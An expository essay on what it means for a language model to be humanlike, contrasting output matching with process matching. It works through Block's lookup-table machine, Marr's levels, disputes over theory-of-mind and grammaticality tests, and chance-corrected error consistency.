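# Output matching and process matching as criteria of humanlikeness in language models

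## What it can mean for a language model to be humanlike

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it (strictly, each next token, which may be a whole word or a piece of one). Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, describe these probabilities as a model's prime output. Developers train the program on very large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The models behind chat products then go through post-training, in which developers train them further on example conversations and on ratings of their replies, until they answer questions and follow instructions as an assistant would.

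A user normally sees one answer, which is a small part of what the model computed. How humanlike the model looks can depend on how a researcher measures its output. Suppose a question allows only the replies "yes" and "no", and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. If the program always prints the likelier word, a hundred runs give a hundred yeses. If it samples, which means picking a word at random in proportion to its probability, a hundred runs give about seventy. With some models, a researcher can also read the 0.7 directly, without generating an answer. If seventy people in a hundred say yes, the model matches them closely when the researcher uses sampling or the probability itself, but not when the program always prints the likelier word. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, use the term "linking hypothesis" for the rule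 that turns a model's output into something comparable with a human measurement, and they warn that a strong fit under one rule may disappear under another.

Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists now give language models many of the tests they give to people, and they often report humanlike results, but they do not all mean the same thing by "humanlike". The difference matters most when someone reasons from people to models. For example, someone might conclude that because people give a certain answer out of a certain motive, a model that gives the same answer has the same motive, meaning a state that leads it to pursue an outcome across many situations and by varied means. Whether that inference is justified depends on what kind of likeness the tests have established.

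### Four criteria and an invented test

The simplest criterion is an *accuracy match*, in which a model gets about the same share of questions right as people do. A model has an *error match* with people when it gets the same questions wrong as they do, and in the same ways. It has a *population match* when its answers over many runs, or over many personas (characters whose words the model produces), are distributed like the answers of different people. These are all kinds of *output matching*, which is agreement between a model's answers and people's answers to the same inputs, regardless of how the answers are produced.

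*Process matching* is agreement between the steps or internal states that lead a model to its answers and those that lead people to theirs. Anyone who claims it has to state the level of detail at which the processes agree, because any two processes differ when examined closely enough. The distinction between output and process matching is close to the one that the cognitive scientists Hu, Sosa and Ullman draw between matching human behaviour and matching human computation.

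A hypothetical example shows the difference between output matching and process matching. Five people do ten sums in their heads under a time limit. Sums 1 to 6 are short, and everyone gets them right. Sums 7 to 10 need several carries. Two people get sum 7 right, and only one person gets each of the other three right. The individual scores are 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, an average of 7 out of 10. Four language models then take the same test.

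Model A also scores 7, which matches the human average, but its errors are bizarre for a person because it misses sums 1, 2 and 3 and gets all the hard ones right. If we count a sum as agreement when both parties are right or both are wrong, Model A agrees with the average person on 4 of the ten sums, while two people agree on 8.2 on average.

Model B gets sums 1 to 7 right and misses 8, 9 and 10, giving the same wrong totals that people usually give. It matches people in accuracy and in errors. On average, it agrees with a person on 8.8 of the ten sums, which is more than the people agree with one another. But it gives the same ten answers on every run, and only one of the five people gave that exact set.

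Model C contains a table with the five people's answer sheets. On each run it picks one sheet at random and prints it. Over many runs it reproduces the average, the errors and the whole spread of answers without adding anything up. If one digit in sum 4 is changed, the model has no answer for the new sum.

Model D is stipulated to add column by column from the right and carry, as the five people do, so it meets the process criterion. Its score depends on how often it drops a carry, which the description does not specify.

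| | Accuracy | Errors | Population | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | no | unknown |
| Model B | yes | yes | no | unknown |
| Model C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model D | depends on its slips | depends on its slips | depends on its slips | yes |

### Why answers do not fix the process

Model C looks like a trick because its table covers only ten sums. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that uses a far larger table to take the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden respondent and has to decide whether it is a person. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, since the stock of words and the hour are both finite. A large team of programmers finds and stores every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout, perhaps by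 working out how a particular person would reply. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. The judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on until the hour is up. The machine replies sensibly whatever the judge types, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

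Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, but not that an intelligent being must work as people do. He also imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, and whose psychology turns out to depend on quite different mechanisms. Calling them unintelligent for that reason would be chauvinism. So a language model that lacks the human process may still be intelligent, though it is doubtful whether facts about people apply to it.

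The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. He estimates that an hour's conversation would require roughly 10<sup>1500</sup> strings (a hundred sentences, each chosen from about 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences), which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. One could repair the claim by requiring an intelligent system to get its answers without such an explosion of stored or searched possibilities. But Block points out that this is a condition on the system's inner workings, so anyone who adds it concedes his point.

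Block's argument seems right, but it is less helpful for understanding actual language models, which cannot store 10<sup>1500</sup> strings and must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block establishes that sensible answers do not entail any particular process. How much more likely they make one process than another is a separate, harder question.

Two processes can lie behind one set of answers in quite ordinary programs too. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a small example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and prints 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It may be computing

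(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

or it may be computing the same product and then adding (2n − n) where the formula above adds n. No input will ever separate these programs by their results. Yet a machine that runs the longer one doubles a number and subtracts, and a machine that runs the shorter one does neither. (The example also shows how little a short test can settle. For inputs 1 to 5 the product is zero, so a tester who stopped at 5 could not have told either program from one that simply copies its input.)

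Programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs are *weakly equivalent*. They are *strongly equivalent* if their intermediate states also correspond one to one, so that whenever one program would go from one state to another, the other would go between the corresponding states. Buller cites Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984) for the distinction. Pylyshyn treated the idea that thinking is computation as a literal hypothesis. On that view, a psychologist needs to know which program the mind runs, and a program that produces the same results as the mind is only one of indefinitely many candidates, because anything computable can be computed in indefinitely many ways. Output matching is even weaker than weak equivalence, because an experiment covers only some of the possible inputs. Process matching is a looser form of strong equivalence that requires the states to correspond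 only at a stated level of detail.

Evidence about the steps between question and answer has to come from something other than the answers, such as how long they take. Buller's example is a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, who showed people a list of one to six digits and, two seconds later, asked them whether a particular digit had been on it. A person could search the remembered list and stop on reaching the digit, or search the whole list regardless, and would give the same answer either way. People took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference, which suggests that they searched the whole list even though stopping at the digit would have been more efficient.

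Writers on language models often describe this in terms taken from the vision scientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), Marr distinguished three levels at which one has to understand a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm covers the form in which it holds its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that leads from one to the other. The level of implementation covers the physical device. A cash register computes addition because the rules that shoppers expect (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference) are the rules of addition. It may work on decimal digits, adding the right-hand column first and carrying. A child with a pencil may use exactly the same algorithm, with a different physical implementation. Shah and colleagues apply the scheme to language models,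 noting that a model might match people at the computational level by solving the same task, but differ from them at the algorithmic level. Marr's terms can confuse readers because his "computational" level is the most abstract of the three, while people who speak of matching human "computation" usually mean something closer to his algorithm.

The child and the cash register illustrate what philosophers call *multiple realizability*, the idea that different physical things can do the same job. Block's *What is functionalism* gives the example of the kidney, which science defines by its role in filtering the blood and keeping certain chemicals in balance. Marr's example is a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's building set, which plays tic-tac-toe using the standard algorithm that cannot lose. A language model running on silicon could therefore match a human process, because an algorithm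 that runs on neurons may also run on chips. But different algorithms can also perform the same task, just as different materials can run the same algorithm, so success at a human task doesn't prove that a model uses the human algorithm.

An output match can still be evidence of a process match, and shared errors are better evidence than shared successes. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two successive algorithms for matching up the images from the two eyes, and experiments on human vision counted against the first and supported the second. The best reason to care about shared errors is that they reduce the number of candidate processes, even though a table like Model C's can copy errors as easily as right answers.

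Researchers disagree about how much a match in outputs narrows the range of possible processes. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) respond to critics who hold that a match at Marr's computational level supports no conclusions about the algorithm. One critic, Philip Resnik, imagines aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything people ever wrote, and asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their heads to correspond to ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation.

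Futrell and Mahowald are more hopeful. They expect systems that solve the same hard problem to converge on similar solutions, and they point to parallels already found between artificial networks and the visual system. They grant that convergence may not happen and that researchers have to look inside the systems to find out. They are right that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from studying the sharks, but that doesn't justify assuming that the sharks use echoes.

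Chemla and Nefdt add a reason for caution about inferring a shared process from matching output. Laboratories build many models, keep those that do well on the standard tests and drop the rest. When a surviving model passes a test of humanlike grammar, it does so partly because of that selection. This does not rule out a shared process, but a match that developers have spent years selecting for is weaker evidence of one than a match that nobody was aiming at.

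### Why the criteria do not form a strict order

A model that meets the process criterion may fail the others, so the criteria do not form a ranking, with accuracy at the bottom and process at the top, in which meeting the highest means meeting the rest. Suppose that Model D adds column by column as the five people do, but never drops a carry. It scores 10, so its accuracy is not human, and it shows neither the human errors nor the human spread. It agrees with the average person on 7 sums out of ten, against 8.8 for Model B, whose inner workings could be anything. A researcher who had only the answer sheets would call Model B the more humanlike of the two.

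Whether the flawless Model D shares the human process depends on the level of detail at which the two are compared. Losing track of carries may be part of how people add, and Model D never does it. Model D still qualifies if the claim is only about the order of the steps, because the slips are then noise on top of the process, but it fails if the claim extends to how a limited memory holds the carried digit. People who disagree over whether some model "thinks like us" may disagree only about the level of detail.

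A model can also meet one output criterion and fail another. A model that always gives the most common human reply matches the majority on every sum, but it misses all of sums 7 to 10 and scores 6, a point below the human average. With ten hard sums of the same kind, it would score 0, against 2.5 for people. Another model could match the human spread of scores, with runs of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, but make none of the human errors because all its misses fall on the easy sums.

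Human weakness also makes imitation easier. Block remarks that his machine converses perfectly, whereas people misread sentences, get bored, ramble and complain about the test. He suggests that a machine that had to do only as well as most people could get by with a fairly small store of conversations and some tricks like those in a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private, though it was only about two hundred lines long. It picked out key words such as "father", changed "me" to "you", and turned the user's remarks into questions.

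## Matching human accuracy in theory of mind and grammar tests

Comparing a model's accuracy with that of humans requires a set of questions, an answer key, a rule for turning the model's output into an answer, and a human score on the same questions. Researchers have to make choices about each of these. In two disputes, one about theory of mind and one about grammar, researchers who chose differently have drawn opposite conclusions about largely the same models.

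A score can mislead in either direction. A model may be wrong for the wrong reasons or, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) put it in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, right for the wrong reasons. In their example, Anne puts her fork in the kitchen and leaves, and Sally then moves the fork to the bedroom. When asked where Anne will look for it, a model might correctly answer "in the kitchen" only because forks are usually in kitchens, without taking account of what Anne saw.

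When a model fails a test of an ability it has, the cause is often the format of the question, which may also demand another skill. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2026), Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could learn English sentence structure as well as any other model and still fail a test that asked which sentences were grammatical. Such extra requirements are called *auxiliary demands*. Developmental psychologists have the same problem with children, some of whom fail a task but show the ability when the task is simplified.

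### False beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it with a *false-belief task*. In the best-known version, Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. A child who hears this story has to say where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it. To answer that Sally will look on the table, the child has to separate Sally's belief from the facts. A child who keeps track only of the sandwich will answer "under the couch" both times. Another version uses a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and asks what someone who has read the label thinks is inside.

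The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories of both kinds to 11 language models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 75% of the tasks, which Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe as comparable to the performance of six-year-olds. The published stories may have appeared in the models' training text, so Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new ones, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The children's scores came from earlier studies that used other stories, so the comparison covers only overall percentages and cannot show whether GPT-4 and the children had trouble with the same things.

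Kosinski argued that either theory of mind had emerged in the models without anyone planning it, or the classic tasks do not measure it in people. Hu, Sosa and Ullman reject this choice by comparing the tasks to the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and watches whether they touch their own forehead on seeing their reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still be a good one for children. A test's validity for people depends on how people pass it, and a machine may pass it in a different way.

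Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, made a better-controlled comparison by running the models repeatedly on a battery of tests that 1,907 people also took. GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but poorly at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful or awkward without realising it. LLaMA2, a weaker model from Meta, outperformed people only on the faux pas test.

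LLaMA2 outscored GPT-4 on understanding social blunders, but its advantage turned out to be illusory when Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the relevant fact. They suspect that LLaMA2 was biased towards answering that speakers are ignorant, which is the right answer in a faux pas story whether or not the model has followed the story. GPT-4 appeared to infer that the speaker was ignorant but did not commit to that conclusion. The original test had therefore overstated LLaMA2's understanding and understated GPT-4's, and the follow-up questions were needed to show this.

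### The transparent bag

In 2023, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist who co-wrote the 2025 paper, published slightly altered versions of the classic stories. In one, the bag of popcorn marked "chocolate" is made of transparent plastic. Sam reads the label, but she can see the popcorn, so she has no reason to believe the label. GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, had correctly answered that the label on an opaque bag would mislead Sam, but it gave the same answer for the transparent bag. Other researchers found similar failures in other models.

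Hu, Sosa and Ullman think the two camps disagree because they mean different things by "having" theory of mind. A person observes an action, A, and infers a mental state, M, through some computation, f. A model given the same A arrives at M′ through f′. People who credit models with theory of mind mostly show an output match (M = M′), meaning that the model gives the same answers as people. Those who deny it mostly want to know whether there is also a process match (f = f′), meaning that the model reaches its answers in the same way. Both camps can be right, since M can equal M′ on the standard stories while f and f′ differ.

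Hu, Sosa and Ullman believe that tests should aim at the underlying computation, f. They argue that theory of mind is involved in too many behaviours for any list of them to be complete, just as nobody could test multiplication by listing every product. They also admit that psychologists have not settled what f is in people. People may use a rough theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions to infer the beliefs and desires behind an action. They may instead imagine themselves in the other person's place, or judge directly from visible cues. A critic who says that a model lacks the human computation is therefore comparing the model with something still in dispute.

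The diagnosis explains much of the dispute but is slightly too simple, because Ullman's evidence also consisted of answers. The critics compared M and M′ on a new story, which they chose because the suspected shortcut and the human computation would give different answers. Nobody examined f′ when GPT-3.5 failed on the transparent bag.

### Whether a failure shows a different computation

The critics argue, roughly, that if the model and people used the same computation, they would give the same answer about the transparent bag. Since people answer "popcorn" and GPT-3.5 answers "chocolate", the critics conclude that the computations differ. That inference is sound, because two systems that reliably give different answers to the same question must differ somewhere. But it supports a conclusion about theory of mind only if they differ in the part that works out what other people believe, and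 if people do get the answer right.

Critics who tested language models on altered theory of mind stories had assumed that people would still answer correctly. Hu, Sosa and Ullman report that when Strachan and colleagues gave such stories to human participants, the participants also did worse than on the original stories, although the models did worse still. An altered story is longer and has more to keep track of, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with reasoning about beliefs.

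Finding where the two differ is harder. Answering correctly requires knowing that people can see through transparent plastic, concluding that Sam sees popcorn, and giving what she sees more weight than what she reads. A model that fails because it does not connect "transparent" with seeing inside lacks a piece of physical knowledge, but it may still reason correctly about beliefs. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend a control condition. Here, a researcher could ask what is visible from outside the bag. If the model answers "popcorn" but still says Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, missing physical knowledge does not explain the failure.

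Written stories also pose a problem that puppets do not, because people assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason. In one item from a set of altered stories, a hard drive holds audio files and "yet, confusingly" carries the label "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" suggests, before the boss has spoken, that somebody will be confused. Post-training rewards models for reading cooperatively, which usually helps them understand people but may lead them to give such hints too much weight and fail the item.

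Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against two mistakes. *Auxiliary oversight* is overlooking how side demands can make a competent model fail. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is dismissing a model's strategy as incompetent merely because people use a different one. The second warning, which recalls Block's Martians, is a reason not to deny that such a model is competent, but it doesn't show that the model is humanlike.

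Ullman found that GPT-3.5 gave the same answer whether or not Sam could see into the bag. Its correct answer to the original story therefore cannot have depended, as a person's would, on her being unable to see inside. This does not tell us which shortcut GPT-3.5 used, or that it had no means of representing beliefs at all. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend the approach of researchers on animal minds, who build a case gradually by ruling out alternatives such as learned association. Kosinski had included some control stories for this purpose, and Pang and colleagues ask for more.

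A pass on the altered stories would have been even harder to interpret, because when critics publish a failure, a company can train its model on that example. Hu, Sosa and Ullman call this "training away" and compare it to a multiplication program that adds each missed product to a table, which raises its score but doesn't make it able to multiply. They advise researchers to use openly available models that stay fixed after release.

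### Newer models on the same stories

Later models do much better on altered stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, among them DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini and a version of Anthropic's Claude. Models went completely wrong on only two alterations, which the paper labels 2A and 2B. One of these stories involves a character called Adu and a flower that someone moves. The summary of Claude's reasoning mistakenly began "This is a classic false belief task".

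The paper concedes that this looks like a habit picked up from training text, but it favors another explanation, that a reader has to picture the scene before the difference from the classic story becomes obvious. Either may be right. The summary of the model's reasoning suggests to me that the story's familiar shape had at least some influence, although such summaries are weak evidence about what produced an answer. Picturing a scene is also an auxiliary demand, so the earlier dispute about GPT-3.5 recurs at a higher level of performance.

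Testing fixed, openly available models avoids the problem of developers training failures away. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott and colleagues tested 41 such models from five families. According to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what a character in the story could know, but the statistics of language did not fully account for the effect found in people. This result is more informative than a pass mark because it shows how answers change when only the character's knowledge changes. It also leaves open the possibility that people use something that cannot be learned from word patterns alone.

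A model that can answer questions about beliefs may still fail to act on the answers. In 2023 another team found that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track what characters believed but struggled to use this to choose an action. *EnactToM* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents must coordinate in a simulated space, shows the same gap in newer systems. Several models score much higher on direct questions about who knows what than on tasks that require them to use the answer. The paper compares this with the division in people between fast, automatic tracking of beliefs and slower, deliberate reasoning about them. The comparison seems strained, because people often handle social situations with the fast system without being able to explain how, whereas these models are better at answering questions about beliefs than at acting on them.

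### Asking a model about grammar

Linguists find out what people know about their language largely by asking them whether sentences sound right. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) applies this method to three OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the ChatGPT of February 2023. The test had 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, with ten for each of eight grammatical phenomena, such as the order of adverbs. Each model received each sentence ten times, in random order, after the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Eighty native speakers also took the test, each judging the ten sentences for one phenomenon ten times.

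The models answered 57% of the questions correctly. Half of the sentences were grammatical, so always answering yes would have scored 50%, and the models came close to doing that, answering yes 75% of the time. Text-davinci-003 answered yes 89% of the time and was 56% accurate, which implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and about 84% of the ungrammatical ones, so it distinguished between them only slightly. People did no better than the models on grammatical sentences but far better on ungrammatical ones, where no model scored above chance.

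The models also answered inconsistently, with an average of 1.8 out of ten answers to a repeated sentence differing from the model's most common answer. People were more consistent on the ungrammatical sentences and, unlike the models, became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues took this as evidence against the models having humanlike knowledge of grammar. I give it less weight than the models' bias toward "yes", because the models ran on their default settings, and sampling alone makes answers vary unless the probability of "yes" is close to 0 or 1.

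But inconsistent answers did not cause the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues kept only the most frequent answer for each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose to 85%.

### One pair of sentences, two methods

Dentella and colleagues use the pair "I ate an apple" and "I eated an apple" to explain what knowing a rule means. If a model is asked about each sentence ten times and answers yes ten times to "ate" and eight times to "eated", it is right 12 of 20 times (60%) and has a strong bias towards yes.

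A researcher can also skip the question and measure the probability that the model assigns to the sentence itself. The usual measure is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. Say the model's surprisals for "I", "ate", "an" and "apple" are 5, 10, 4 and 5 bits, for a total of 24. In "I eated an apple", "eated" has a surprisal of 20 bits and the other words have the same surprisals as before, so the total is 34. The difference of 10 bits means that the model assigns "I ate an apple" about a thousand times the probability of "I eated an apple", so it gets the pair right by this method.

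The two results are compatible. One method measures the probability of the word "yes" after a question about a sentence, and the other measures the probability of the sentence itself. A model, like many people, can be good at producing English and bad at answering questions about it.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) applied the second method to the sentences of Dentella and colleagues. For each sentence, they wrote a second that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, forming a *minimal pair*. The text-davinci models, which had scored close to chance when questioned, assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in all or nearly all pairs for seven of the eight phenomena.

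The exception was centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People got only 47% of the centre-embedding sentences right. One of Dentella and colleagues' ungrammatical sentences, about a stolen trophy and an athlete whom a restaurant had hired, lacks the verb "won" that should connect the athlete with the trophy, and the gap is easy to miss.

The probabilities also matched differences in how many people accepted each sentence. The higher a sentence's surprisal (the less probable it was under the model) relative to its partner, the fewer people tended to accept it, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The match therefore extends beyond overall accuracy to which sentences people doubt.

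### The charge of double standards

In their *Reply to Hu et al*, published alongside Hu and colleagues' paper in 2024, Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that people and models had taken different tests. People had judged single sentences, while the models only had to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. More than half the sentences were new, because Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had written them to complete the pairs. Leivada, Günther and Dentella also objected that Hu and colleagues had compared human judgments with model probabilities, although Hu had argued in earlier work that a model's prompted judgments differ from its probabilities.

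Leivada and colleagues argued that a sentence is grammatical or ungrammatical regardless of how it compares with other sentences. If surprisal reflects grammaticality, some threshold should therefore separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which would have higher surprisal. They looked for the best threshold in the surprisals that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had published. It classified 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost exactly what the models had scored when questioned.

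Adding two sentences to the apple example, again with invented numbers, shows how a model can get every pair right and still fail this test.

| Sentence | Grammatical | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| I ate an apple | yes | 24 |
| I eated an apple | no | 34 |
| Cordelia ate a quince | yes | 45 |
| Cordelia eated a quince | no | 55 |

The model is right about both pairs. But a threshold of 30 bits rejects Cordelia's grammatical sentence, and a threshold of 50 accepts "I eated an apple". No threshold classifies more than three of the four sentences correctly, and a longer list of subjects and fruits would make the problem worse.

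### The formal argument for minimal pairs

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues argue that this is just what one should expect. They treat a sentence as the result of two things: a message that somebody wanted to convey, and whether the person put it into words grammatically. The probability of a string of words, s, is then a sum over every message m and over both values of g, which records whether the wording is grammatical:

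P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording and that people seldom make errors. Almost all the probability of a grammatical string then comes from its own message, so that

log P(grammatical string) ≈ log P(m)

Let ε be the small probability of an error, and K the number of different errors that someone could make at that point. For an ungrammatical string one error away from the right wording, leaving aside other messages that might have produced it,

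log P(ungrammatical string) ≈ log P(m) + log(ε / K)

Subtracting one line from the other removes the message term. If people make an error in one sentence out of a hundred and there are ten possible errors, ε/K is one in a thousand, and the ungrammatical string should be about 10 bits more surprising than its partner, whether the sentence is about apples or quinces. When two sentences have different messages, the message terms don't cancel, so an ungrammatical sentence with a common message can easily be more probable than a grammatical sentence with a rare one. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

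Hu, Wilcox and colleagues drew three predictions from this and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2, the far larger Llama-3-70B and two Chinese models. They predicted that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be correlated, because the sentences share a message, and found that they were. They also predicted that differences in how acceptable people found the two sentences would follow differences in log probability, which held in both languages. Finally, they predicted that the correlation would weaken as the two sentences differed more in meaning. It did in English, but the human judgments in Chinese showed no clear weakening.

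The third prediction was that probability would separate unpaired sentences poorly. The English models chose the right member of a pair about 80% of the time. But when Hu, Wilcox and colleagues pooled all the sentences, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no separation. Correcting for sentence length and rare words helped only a little.

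I think this rules out the threshold test. A model that had learned exactly how often English speakers write each string would fail it, so failing it is no evidence that a model doesn't know grammar. But the argument starts from how texts are produced, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues say it applies to any model with a reasonably accurate distribution over strings. It justifies reading a preference for "ate" over "eated" as sensitivity to grammar, but it doesn't show what inside the model produces the preference.

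Hu, Wilcox and colleagues also quote an objection from Leivada, Dentella and Günther that needing a comparison already makes models different from people, who can judge a sentence by itself. The model gives each string a probability separately, and the researcher compares them, subtracting one from the other to remove the effect of the message. Still, the objection has some force, because a person who reads "The moons emerge" can see that the grammar is fine despite the oddness of several moons, while the string's probability doesn't separate grammar from meaning.

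### Putting the same question to people and models

To avoid a double standard, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also gave the models the same instructions as people. In the original test, people had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could reply in any words. With the human instructions, every model except text-davinci-002 lost its bias toward answering yes. Both text-davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which Dentella and colleagues had not tested, scored higher than people.

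Leivada and colleagues objected to how Hu, Mahowald and colleagues scored the models' replies. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and the final C was counted as the answer "correct". No person would reply like that, and the reply should not have received credit, but an isolated reply like this does little to explain how GPT-4 could outscore people.

A model that scores higher than people does not match their accuracy, and the answer key here is also open to question. Dentella and colleagues attributed the human mistakes to tiredness, distraction and some variation between speakers, but Hu, Mahowald and colleagues found a pattern in them. On sentences that use "themselves" for one person, participants fell into two groups, one that agreed with the key and one that accepted everything, which looks more like two varieties of English than like lapses of attention.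 The key also marks sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, so a model that rejects them all gets full marks, even though 43% of participants accepted them.

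## Matching human errors question by question

A model can match people's overall score and still miss different questions, as Model A did with its sums. Beyond the overall score, researchers compare the direction of an effect, its size, or agreement on single questions, and reports often fail to distinguish these. Suppose people answer 90% of a test's easy questions correctly and 60% of its hard ones. A model that scores 90% and 30% matches people in *effect direction*, because it also does worse on the hard questions, but its score drops twice as much as theirs. A model that scores 90% and 60% matches the size of the effect too. The hard questions it misses may still be ones that most people get right, which only a comparison of single questions would show.

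Matching the direction of a change in human scores is by far the easiest. If a model's score moved at random when the condition changed, it would still have a 50% chance of moving in the same direction as people's scores.

### Correcting for chance

The usual measure of agreement on single questions comes from research on vision. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared people with neural networks that recognise objects in images. They counted two respondents as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The raw count is misleading, because two respondents who are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of the images even if their errors are independent.

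So they first calculated how much agreement to expect by chance. If the respondents' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This gives

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

*Error consistency* is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be. Statisticians know the formula as Cohen's kappa (κ):

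κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two respondents who are each right on 80 of 100 questions have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Their κ depends on how much their errors overlap.

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| As expected by chance | 64 | 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
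| Half | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| Complete | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain κ for two equally accurate respondents by imagining that one copies some of the other's results. If one copied the other's result on 37.5% of the questions and answered the rest independently, the expected κ would be 0.375.

The score ignores which wrong answer each respondent gave. If the right answer to a sum is 52, and one respondent answers 42 while the other answers 17, they count as agreeing. Matching errors also requires going wrong in the same ways, so κ measures only part of the match. In 2025, Goel and colleagues proposed a variant that compares the answers themselves.

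### The human ceiling and the size of the test

People don't reach the maximum κ of 1 with one another, so the fair upper limit for judging a model's 0.33 is the *human ceiling*, the average κ between pairs of people who took the same test.

In one experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The 1,280 images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, while ResNet-50, a standard network, had an average κ of 0.068 with people. CORnet-S made errors no more like people's than ResNet-50 did, although its designers had modelled it on the brain's visual system. Its κ was 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50.

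On the ten sums, the five people have an average κ of 0.56 with one another, which is the ceiling. Model A averages −0.42 with them, and Model B averages 0.71. Model B exceeds the ceiling because it is right and wrong on the same sums as one fairly typical member of the group, whereas the ceiling also includes pairs of less typical people. Its higher score does not mean that it is more humanlike than the five people.

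Ten sums would be far too few in practice. In simulations, Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 questions, chosen to keep accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. When they reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with people, the gap between models and people held up, but the differences between neighbouring models did not. In Brain-Score, which ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour, any of the models ranked second to tenth on error consistency could have been second.

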